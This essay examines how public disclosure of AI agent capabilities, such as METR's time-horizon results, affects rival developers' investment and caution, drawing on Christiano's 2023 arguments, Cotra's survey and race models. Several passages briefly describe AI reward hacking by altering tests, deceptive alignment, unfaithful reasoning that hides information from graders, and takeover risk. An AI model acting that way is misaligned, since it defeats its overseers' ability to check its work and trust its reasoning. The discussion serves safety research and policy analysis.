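# How disclosing what AI agents can do affects rivals' investment in them

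## What is disclosed, who learns from it, and how it could move investment

Companies that build artificial intelligence regularly show outsiders what their systems can do by launching products, publishing test scores and research papers, and making claims to investors and reporters. Independent evaluators also test many of these systems and publish the results. Customers, governments and safety researchers use this information, and so do competing developers, who may respond by spending more, changing what they work on, or testing less before release. Capability disclosure means any public sign of what a system can do, whether a test result, product, paper, safety warning, leak or rumour. Race dynamics means that each developer's pace or caution depends on what it believes its rivals are doing.

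The question of whether disclosure speeds up a race between developers is most pressing for language model agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents that write software and run experiments can help build the next generation of AI, so progress in a race to build agents could speed up further progress. Safety researchers were already arguing in 2023 over whether publishing tests of agents would do more to inform the public or to speed up developers.

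### What an agent is made of

A language model agent pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as running code or browsing the web, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a message and stops. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a language model plus a scaffold, the program that surrounds it. The paper comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the scaffold gives the model tools and manages the loop of interaction. To repair a faulty program, for instance, the model writes a command to open a file, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes its next command. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text.

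Training shapes how well the model does this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, credits this method with recent gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

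These parts differ greatly in cost. Training a large model takes chips and data centres, while a small team of engineers can write a scaffold. A rival investing in agents may therefore buy computing power, pay people to build training tasks, or move a few engineers to a new team. Published spending figures would probably reflect only the computing power.

### What developers and evaluators disclose

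A product launch usually brings several disclosures at once. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article in the newsletter Latent.Space about OpenAI's launch of that model on 3 September, links to benchmark scores, demonstrations and a system card (the developer's own document on a model's abilities and risks), all of which were public that day.

Anthropic also disclosed capabilities in the filing for its public share offering, where it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The threshold is roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress that Anthropic can plausibly attribute to AI doing the research. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures on how well agents do the work of the companies' own staff, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, has pressed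 Anthropic to do the same.

Outside evaluators sometimes disclose agents' weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. A rival could respond to that result by delaying investment or by working to fix the faults it revealed.

### The running example: METR's time horizon

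The best-known measure of agents is METR's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying METR's chart closely for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down.

METR's large update of 20 November 2026 included *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported the main results. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold rise in a year, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did worse on work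 that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use.

The calculation behind a time horizon starts with people. METR pays skilled software engineers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks lasting from one second to 30 hours, and more than 800 human attempts. Agents then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally they fitted a curve for each agent:

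p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When a task's length equals the horizon, the term in brackets is zero and the probability of success is one half.

OpenAI's model o3, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the factor for o3 was five, the curve implies that it succeeds 80% of the time on 22-minute tasks and 20% of the time on tasks of about nine hours. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can keep running. METR adds that its human testers have little background on each task, so a two-hour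 task resembles two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor.

A rival could rely more on the trend in time horizons than on any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimates are weakest for long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November suite contains much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human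 times are estimates.

Comparisons between models' time horizons are more reliable than the individual estimates, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. The size of a lead is still hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the step from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer whose model has half the leader's horizon could therefore be close behind or far behind, depending on where the two horizons fall on the scale.

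The figures that companies publish about their own staff's work suggest that agents are less capable than METR's chart implies. Naam calculated that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one in Google's. An investor who had seen only METR's chart would value agents much more highly than one who had seen only the internal data.

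### Four routes to a rival's investment

Proof of feasibility is news that something can be done, without details of how. Suppose a research director gives a project one chance in ten and declines to fund it, and then another firm succeeds. The director now doubts only whether their own team can do the same, so the project may look worth funding, perhaps with staff moved from competing approaches. If disclosure affects investment in this way, firms that had doubted the idea should start projects soon after the news, even if no method has been published, while firms already working on it should change little. METR's November report contained little news of this kind, since the models were public and the trend was familiar. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) probably contained more. Newsroom America described its finding as a possible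 doubling of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Rivals could therefore learn that such a speed-up may be achievable, but little about how to achieve it.

A rival can learn its relative position from a disclosure, meaning how far ahead or behind it is, even if it has known for years that the capability was possible. A rival that learns of another's progress may speed up (pursuit), for instance by bringing forward a training run or a release. It may instead slow down or quit (deterrence), perhaps to specialise in something else. When a rival is responding to its relative position, its response varies with the size of the gap. The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores", which fits pursuit, although the article doesn't identify any budget or schedule that changed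 because of a score.

Know-how consists of the methods, data and practical skill needed to reproduce a capability. Economists call it a spillover when one firm's research benefits others who don't pay for it. A rival that gains know-how can copy a training method or a scaffold design and reach the same capability at lower cost. Its total spending could then fall, because it needs fewer experiments, or rise, because each experiment has a higher expected return. Signs of this route would be that the same techniques appear in the rival's systems, and that rivals catch up faster after detailed publications than after the release of scores alone.

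Evaluations can also carry some know-how. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed attempts by cause and found that an early GPT-4 agent repeated failed actions in 12 of 31 attempts. The later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 but abandoned the task too early in 16. An engineer at any company could use those counts to decide what to fix next. Anthropic evidently worries about leaking know-how, since it described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Nobody has measured how much the redacted material would have helped a rival.

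Pressure from customers, investors and recruits can lead a company to change its investment even when its own managers have learned nothing new. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, sometimes on launch day and sometimes well afterwards. A rival's engineers can try the model as soon as it is out, but a pension fund or corporate buyer probably has not, so the score is news to them. The rival might then rush out a comparable product, raise pay to keep its researchers, or raise capital while investors are eager. Evidence for this route would be lost contracts, a falling share price or departures that come before the company's decision. Publicity should also matter more than novelty, so a widely reported score should draw a response even when specialists already knew the result.

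A single disclosure can affect investment through all four routes, and outsiders can rarely tell which one a manager had in mind unless the company's internal reaction becomes public.

### More money, different projects, less care

A rival can respond to a disclosure by moving resources between projects, without increasing its total spending. Suppose a company with a fixed budget moves 50 engineers and a tenth of its chips from video generation to coding agents. Its work on agents would speed up while its work on video slowed down. Researchers who measured only capital spending would find no effect, while those who measured only investment in coding agents would find a large one and might mistake it for growth in AI investment as a whole.

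Reduced caution is a separate response. The same company might keep its budget and projects unchanged but cut testing before a release from eight weeks to three. Evidence of this would be the time between the end of training and release, the share of computing power used for safety tests, and whether the company waits for outside evaluators. Spending and staffing would not reveal it. Less testing increases the danger at any given level of capability, whereas extra investment mainly gets agents to that level sooner.

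Extra investment today may also leave fewer easy improvements for later. An overhang is a stock of easy improvements that no one has made yet and that later investment could make quickly. If a disclosure prompts firms to make them now, part of the early speed-up is progress that would otherwise have happened later, so counting the projects started in the following months would overstate the lasting effect.

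### Why cause is hard to show

Showing that a disclosure caused a rival's investment requires knowing what the rival would have done without it, which nobody observes. AI developers read the same papers, buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they often plan the same work independently. For example, if a developer's best model has half the leader's time horizon and its progress follows the 3.6-month doubling trend, it will match the leader's present level in 3.6 months even if its managers never hear of the leader's result. Catching up within a few months is therefore weak evidence of a reaction. Internal plans from before the disclosure would be far better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

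Timing also makes the effect of disclosure hard to isolate. A competitor that changed its plans on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra could have been responding to the scores, the product's price, the demonstrations, or customers who had begun to switch. Companies also tend to announce strong results when they have something to sell or are raising money, which may be when the whole industry is investing more anyway. Anthropic's statement about accelerating progress, for example, reached the public in a document for selling shares.

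METR published o3's time horizon on the day OpenAI launched the model, so nobody can separate rivals' response to the score from their response to the product. A researcher could separate the two for some other models, whose scores METR published well after release. METR also skips some releases, so a researcher could compare how rivals behave after models with a published horizon and after models without one. But METR prioritizes models that matter for assessing the risks of autonomous AI, and rivals probably watch those models most closely whether or not METR publishes a score. A cleaner test needs a disclosure whose timing is unrelated to rivals' plans, and a group of similar firms that did not learn of it. Such a group is hard to find because leading AI developers are few and follow one another's news daily.

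## Should agent evaluations be published? Argued estimates and a survey

When safety researchers began to test language model agents in 2023, nobody had measured how rival developers respond to published results, so the people deciding what to publish relied on argument and rough guesses. That July, Paul Christiano wrote an essay in favour of publishing. He was the executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. The team had asked for his views, and he spoke only for himself.

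Christiano wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, the results for particular agents, and detailed accounts of what agents do well and badly. He was also willing to release small improvements in agent design when evaluators could not easily separate them from the results, so his proposal covered some know-how as well as what agents can do. He accepted that sharing all this could raise investment in AI, but he expected it to reduce the danger that concerned him most, AI systems escaping human control and taking power.

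### Christiano's case for publishing

Christiano argued that faster progress on agents might do less harm than faster progress on AI in general, because people could follow what agents were doing. For example, Auto-GPT, an open-source program from spring 2023, gave GPT-4 a goal and ran it in a loop. The model wrote out each step in ordinary language. At every step it was in effect predicting what a person would do next, so Christiano expected it to avoid plans that people would find unacceptable. He was much more worried about end-to-end training, in which developers reward a whole system for its final result and may not understand how it gets there.

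A better scaffold also lets developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano thought this reduced the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. On this view, a rival that reacted to a published test by improving its scaffolds would be moving towards a safer design. He was cautious, because success with agents would also draw money into AI as a whole. He tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance, but advised against speeding them up on purpose.

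He also worried that neglecting agents was creating an overhang. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and if they spent only millions on agents, AI's abilities could jump suddenly when spending on agents rose. He preferred that firms make the easy improvements while models were still fairly weak.

Most of his case rested on public understanding, and he told a commenter that this part of the essay was probably more important than the part about agents. A company that underestimates its own model may protect it poorly against theft, or wrongly assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use. He argued that governments react mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, unless a serious accident happens first. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

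### The overhang calculation

Christiano put numbers on the overhang argument. Suppose that better agents bring AI progress forward by one day today. People lose a day in which to prepare, but the overhang shrinks, so later progress slows a little and people get back r days. If each of those later days is worth v days now, the net effect, measured in today's days, is:

net effect = rv − 1

A positive result means that the speed-up leaves people better prepared. The trade breaks even at rv = 1.

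Christiano's best guess for r was 0.5, and he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He put v at about 2, partly because safety researchers will learn more once they can study failures in systems close to the dangerous ones. Those guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, which is the break-even point. The table gives the result across his range for r. Later days are worth no more than present ones in the first results column and four times as much in the last.

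| Days returned later (r) | Net effect if v = 1 | Net effect if v = 2 | Net effect if v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

When r is zero, people lose a full day no matter how valuable later time is. At v = 2, the result ranges from a loss of one day when r is 0 to a gain of 0.8 days when r is 0.9, and the average is a loss of 0.1 days if all values of r in that range are equally likely. These guesses therefore don't show whether speeding up agents helps or harms. Christiano leaned towards a gain because he thought v could be well above 2. For policy work, he judged one day in 2023 to be far more valuable than two days a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. Two doublings would raise v to 4, and any r above 0.25 would then give a gain.

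Christiano added that r can be negative, in which case a speed-up now causes a further speed-up later. Averaged over every kind of AI progress, r must be zero, because moving everything forward by one day brings the end point forward by one day. Neglected kinds of work therefore tend to have a positive r and crowded kinds a negative one. He put r above zero for software and well below zero for making more or better chips. His argument for agents therefore depends on their being neglected, and it weakens as investment in them grows.

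Christiano used chip purchases to show how early spending could slow later progress. If AI companies buy every available chip, they can train larger models next year, but further growth has to wait first for manufacturers to produce more chips and then for new factories. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #23* (2023), doubted that supply is so fixed, because using up chips faster gives manufacturers a reason to build more of them sooner. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that firms that work on agents early learn how to build them and can apply that skill to stronger models later. Both effects would lower r. Another commenter pointed out that the calculation counts days regained later, which assumes people survive the next jump in capability.

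### Weighing understanding against speed

Christiano's estimate for disclosure as a whole was much more lopsided. He guessed that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities are 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, and he called this a wild guess. For example, if the risk of an AI takeover is 10% and better public understanding cuts it by a fifth, the benefit is two percentage points, and faster progress would add back only 0.2 to 0.4 points. His conclusion could still hold if he were far off about either quantity alone. But if he overstated the benefit threefold and understated the harm threefold, the ratio falls to between about 0.6 and 1.1, which makes publishing roughly neutral or harmful.

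He had several reasons for expecting rivals to respond only weakly. The most enthusiastic developers were already limited by shortages of chips, money and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would add little. Recent progress had come mainly from larger and more efficient models, which developers could build without knowing in detail what those models could do. Researchers also tend to find the same ideas independently, as they did with chain-of-thought prompting (having a model reason step by step). People who build language models already have a good sense of their abilities, so mostly other people learn from published tests.

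But "everyone else" includes the investors and customers who can press a company to spend more. Christiano expected most of the acceleration to come from greater interest and investment and little from better research, so his point about insiders is a weaker reason to discount that acceleration than it first appears.

### The Auto-GPT case

ARC Evals had some direct evidence that its work could spur other people to build agents. In *Managing risks of our own work* (2023), it reported that Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote Auto-GPT, had confirmed in writing that the description of its evaluations in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card inspired the project.

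The size of the description's effect is less clear. ARC Evals thought somebody would soon have built a similar program anyway, because the developers of LangChain, a toolkit for building software around language models, had started independently before the team published anything. Auto-GPT also worked badly, and Christiano observed that such tools caught on before they were useful in practice. The case is therefore good evidence that an evaluation can redirect one programmer's effort, but very weak evidence about the budgets of large developers.

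The team published less than Christiano wanted. It removed complete transcripts of its agents' work and more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses. Its best guess was that fuller publication would have reduced risk, but some people who reviewed a draft had significant concerns, so it chose to be cautious. It planned to share some of the unpublished material with AI companies and policymakers, so redacting that material would have kept it from the public and smaller developers more than from the leading companies.

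### The case against publishing

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged the idea that agents are safe because people can read their steps. He expected developers to train agents end to end on complicated, game-like tasks, since that looked like the fastest way to make them work. Such agents would do more of their planning internally, which would make them hard to inspect. If Habryka was right, any investment in agents that a published test attracts would go into one of the more dangerous ways of building AI. Christiano replied that language models were becoming useful by imitating how humans reason and use tools. He expected end-to-end training to add little and offered to bet on related predictions.

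The two disagreed less about publishing. Habryka still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Zvi Mowshowitz found some merit in Habryka's objection and also favoured sharing by default, though he worried about revealing too much of the evaluators' methods.

A stronger argument against publishing is that a good public benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) makes research more efficient for every developer. A team with 20 ideas for training an agent can try each one, compare the scores and keep the best, even if it never trains a model on the test tasks themselves. The benchmark also gives developers a common target and investors a simple ranking of companies to back.

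In a later forum discussion, one critic combined these points with doubts about the benefits. The critic expected evaluations to speed up AI only slightly, but thought that no score would ever alarm the public the way an accident or an obvious leap in ability would. Another participant argued that people with real power ignore benchmarks. These doubts seriously challenge Christiano's ratio, because if publishing evaluations has no benefit, even a slight acceleration makes it harmful on balance.

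One commenter on Christiano's essay predicted that companies might compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests, but was unsure how harmful this would be. The commenter suggested publishing only the best performance on each task across all models, which would inform the public without ranking the companies. Someone replied for the team that it had so far published only the number of agents that completed each task. METR now publishes separate scores for individual models, and The Star has described a rivalry over them that fits the commenter's prediction.

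Critics have also argued that disclosure shows rivals which direction to take. This came up in a later debate over a proposal that AI companies release internal test results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers access to unreleased models. One participant expected the measures to speed up rivals a great deal, because they would learn which research was paying off, find it easier to raise very large sums, and perhaps train their own models on the leader's outputs. The proposer had once thought announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now believed they would race about as hard as they could anyway. A third participant thought investors and people in the industry already mostly knew what was happening, while governments and the public could dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirmed it.

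None of them had a measurement of the speed-up. The worry is most plausible for unreleased systems, where rivals have the most to learn, and weaker for METR's tests of models that are already public. One participant suggested that forced openness might instead reduce investment, because a company gains less from a discovery it cannot keep secret.

Whether an evaluation does harm also depends on what people would have built without it. A commenter on Christiano's essay gave the example of ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT that a user had told to destroy humanity. If somebody is about to build such an agent anyway, evaluators lose little by trying it first under careful supervision. But if they build a better version than anyone else would have, or build it much sooner, they may cause the harm they wanted to study. They usually can't know in advance which situation they are in.

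### A survey of safety researchers

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, faced the same choice when it considered funding new tests of agents. It planned two requests for proposals (RFPs), one for agent benchmarks and one for broader research on the abilities and effects of language models. According to *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting* (2023), it wanted benchmarks that would help researchers with very different starting views agree on whether extreme capabilities and risks could plausibly emerge soon.

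Ajeya Cotra, who led the work, expected it to bring very capable AI closer, but thought the benefits outweighed that harm. She worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic one is likely to take it, even if most of the others correctly think it harmful. To check whether she was that optimist, she polled her colleagues in the field and reported the results in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (2023).

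Cotra wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and 30 replied. Her main question was "Ignoring opportunity cost, would running this RFP be positive or negative," followed by "according to your all-things-considered view?" Respondents were thus to leave aside whether she had better uses for her time and money. The replies were:

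| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

"Positive" meant that respondents were about as confident as they ever get on disputed questions of AI strategy, so a person who rarely goes above 55% on such questions could choose it at 55%. First instincts were more divided than the final answers. Sixteen people liked the idea at once, while 11 felt torn or found it complicated.

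A majority of the 47 people on Cotra's list supported the project, whatever the 17 who did not answer thought. If all 17 had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour, or 53%. If all 17 had been in favour, the share would have been 89%.

Cotra's choice of whom to ask is a bigger problem. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and known sceptics, but she picked the names herself, and her invitation told people that she expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. One critic pointed out that she had a lot of influence over funding in the field and argued that an independent party should have run the survey. Because the replies were not anonymous, a researcher who hoped for a grant might have hesitated to call the plan harmful. Cotra also disclosed that she was married to one of the respondents, Christiano. The marriage made ARC Evals ineligible for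 the money, and his reply alone could not have changed the survey's result.

Some of the support was conditional, according to the written comments. Habryka leaned positive if the money paid for small training runs of up to about $1 million, but thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training leading models in many game environments. Jonathan Uesato, who answered "Positive", was even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities than about tests of general usefulness, because the former serve safety more directly and do less to advance AI overall.

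Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long pessimistic about AI, answered "No idea". He saw a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and he knew of no workable plan for what to do once a test revealed a dangerous capability. He would have preferred immediate limits on AI's capabilities, with evaluations used to check that companies complied.

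Cotra's results are good evidence that she was not acting against the wishes of most of her colleagues, but they provide almost no evidence about how strongly rivals react. A respondent could expect rivals to invest much more and still vote in favour. Cotra also asked about funding research, not which results researchers should publish.

### How the premises of 2023 have fared

Christiano's view of agents was reasonable when he wrote it. As late as August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly shown reinforcement learning working on a language model at scale in an open-ended field.

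Developers then made the method work on tasks where software can check the answer. *Teaching AI to reason* explains that earlier attempts failed because each step of a model's reasoning was so unreliable that long chains almost never reached a correct answer. Training therefore had almost nothing to reward. Once models began to succeed some of the time, the method became a main source of progress in agents, much as Habryka had predicted.

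In the same exchange, Christiano correctly predicted that models trained this way would still write out reasoning that people could at least superficially follow. But he also thought that agents might reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking appeared. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for instance by altering a test so that faulty code passes. Marks notes in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that models write things like "let's hack" in their reasoning before they do it, so in those cases readable reasoning made the cheating visible but didn't prevent it.

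Developers also can't assume that a model's written reasoning will stay faithful. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that rewarding only the final answer does nothing to keep it so, although its author had earlier described language models as a potentially safe path. The text may look logical while carrying extra information that only the model can use. Rewarding the reasoning itself can make the problem worse, because the model may learn to write whatever its graders favor. OpenAI found that it had accidentally rewarded reasoning in some of its training, and invited outside criticism before publishing an account. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research welcomed the disclosure and argued that AI companies should regularly seek outside feedback on the risks of their systems.

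These developments weaken the claim that rivals who invest in agents are choosing a safe design. They also give outsiders more reason to want published tests, since an agent's safety now depends heavily on training choices that only its developer can see. Christiano had already written that if agents turned out to pose new dangers, he would be even keener to study them early.

The premise that agents are neglected has held up less well. Leading developers now train their models to act as agents, use them in their own research and compete over their scores. They seldom report spending on agents separately, so nobody can compare the total with the millions that Christiano imagined, but agents are plainly no longer neglected. By his reasoning, r should therefore have fallen, perhaps below zero. The value of v has probably fallen too, because it compares the period of powerful AI with the present,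 which is now much closer to that period. With r at 0.2 and v at 1.5, for example, each day of acceleration causes a net loss of 0.7 days, compared with none under his 2023 guesses.

A single disclosure may also accelerate progress less than it would have in 2023, since most firms that could invest in agents already do. To illustrate, a test that once brought progress forward by ten days with no net harm might now bring it forward by one day with a harm of 0.7. The harm depends on both how much rivals respond and the value of each day.

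Progress on agents hasn't obviously slowed, as Christiano hoped it later would. Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The trend doesn't refute him, because progress might now be even faster if firms had left all the easy improvements until now. But anyone who claims that early work on agents slowed later progress has to explain why the pace has roughly doubled.

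The evidence on public understanding is more favourable. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy reported that government institutes in Britain and the United States had used benchmarks from its 2023 programme to test leading models before release, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Sixteen AI companies had also signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Under commitments of this kind, a company promises to act, for example by improving security or pausing training, if a model reaches a certain level of capability, so someone has to test for that capability. Still, the use of a benchmark in testing is weaker evidence of benefit than a company delaying a release because of the result would be.

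Some of the new benchmarks also went out of date quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten human experts in two of five categories on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. Open Philanthropy judged that capability tests were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected. It offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million, with a preference for agent tasks that take leading experts days or longer. Governments would learn more about serious risks from these harder tests, and developers would also gain new targets.

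## Race models: what happens when rivals know each other's progress

Christiano and his critics could only guess how rivals would react to published results. Game theorists have built simplified models of races, in which they specify what each developer wants and knows and then work out what it would do. These models can show when knowing a rival's progress would make a race more dangerous or safer, but not how strongly real companies react.

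Most of the models describe developers' caution and leave out their spending. Each developer's ability is fixed, and news about a rival changes how many precautions the developer drops in order to win.

### A race that the highest score always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race that later researchers have used as a starting point. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability, c, anywhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

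score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They did this for three states of knowledge. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows everyone's.

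The public case is easiest to follow with two teams. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds its rival's by D, and both know it. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a safety level slightly below s − D, so winning is worth about s − D to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, which is the leader's chance of success times the value that the rival places on it. The rival is indifferent between the two when:

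s − D = (1 − e)s

Solving this gives s = D/e. If the leader were any safer, the rival would cut its own precautions and overtake. Being less safe would add risk for no gain. The leader therefore chooses D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1.

When e = 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the rival could win with a level just under 0.3, and would do so because it sees no value in the leader's success. With a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Lowering enmity (e) to 0.5 raises the safety level to 0.4 when the lead is 0.2, and makes the race completely safe when the lead is 0.6.

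With private information, a team can respond only to its own capability. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, the equilibrium safety level is half the team's capability, so a leader with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4 whatever its rival's capability. If a published evaluation reveals that the rival is at 0.6, the lead is only 0.2 and the leader halves its safety level to 0.2. If the evaluation reveals that the rival is at 0.2, the leader raises its safety level to 0.6. Disclosure can therefore make a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer.

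The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams. The overall chance of disaster is the average over every possible pair of teams. A high µ means differences in capability matter more than cutting corners.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
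| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Dropping a few precautions then raises a team's chance of winning only slightly, and the team bears the extra risk whenever it would have won anyway.

Private information is dangerous when both teams are weak, since weak teams take the largest risks and one of them must win, while public information is dangerous when the teams are close. As µ rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/µ², but the chance of a close race falls only as 1/µ, so public information becomes the most dangerous case at high µ. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, however, moving from private to public information cuts the risk from 56% to 42%, so the paper's headline claim that danger rises as teams learn more doesn't always hold.

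Developers already test their own models, so the comparison between private and public information is the most relevant one for published tests of agents. The no-information case was closer to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. An outside evaluation can still teach a company something about its own model. In the race model, that knowledge increases the danger, whereas Christiano expected it to help companies take the right precautions. The race model omits this benefit because its teams choose their level of safety directly and never misjudge what they need.

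### When the better team can lose

In this race, the tiniest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of the set-up but gave the weaker side a chance. They had two states in mind, competing over a technology such as advanced AI or a biological weapon. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the probability that state 1 beats state 2 is:

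P(1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here m is decisiveness, which measures how reliably better performance wins the race. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 98% when m is 20. At m = 0 the states are equally likely to win, and as m grows without limit the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

If one of two evenly matched rivals cuts its safety by a small amount, x, its chance of winning rises by mx/4. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it, so the expected gain is mxes/4. The expected loss is x/2, because it wins half the time anyway and its technology is now less safe. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = 2/(me), and a result above 1 means complete safety. With e = 0.9, both rivals are completely safe at m = 2, but their safety level falls to 0.44 at m = 5, 0.22 at m = 10, and zero when the better performer always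 wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then compared the three information conditions across all pairs of capabilities, using e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44. When decisiveness (m) is very low, all three are safe, because cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances. As decisiveness rises, private information is the most dangerous at first, and public information becomes the most dangerous only when m passes about 6.

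The order changes because, as luck matters more, states that know each other's capabilities become careful sooner than states that know only their own. In a decisive race, where a tiny advantage settles the outcome, states that know they are close compete fiercely. When luck matters more, a small sacrifice of safety improves a state's chances much less, so both quickly become more careful. A state that knows only its own capability can't tell whether its rival is close. If it is weak, it keeps taking risks in case the rival is weak too, and a moderate drop in decisiveness hardly changes its choice. Luck also lets these weak, reckless states win more often.

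The crossing point at 6 applies only to the chosen values. At those values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% with either private or public information, so the extra danger of public information disappears again when decisiveness is extreme. A much more general result is that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information.

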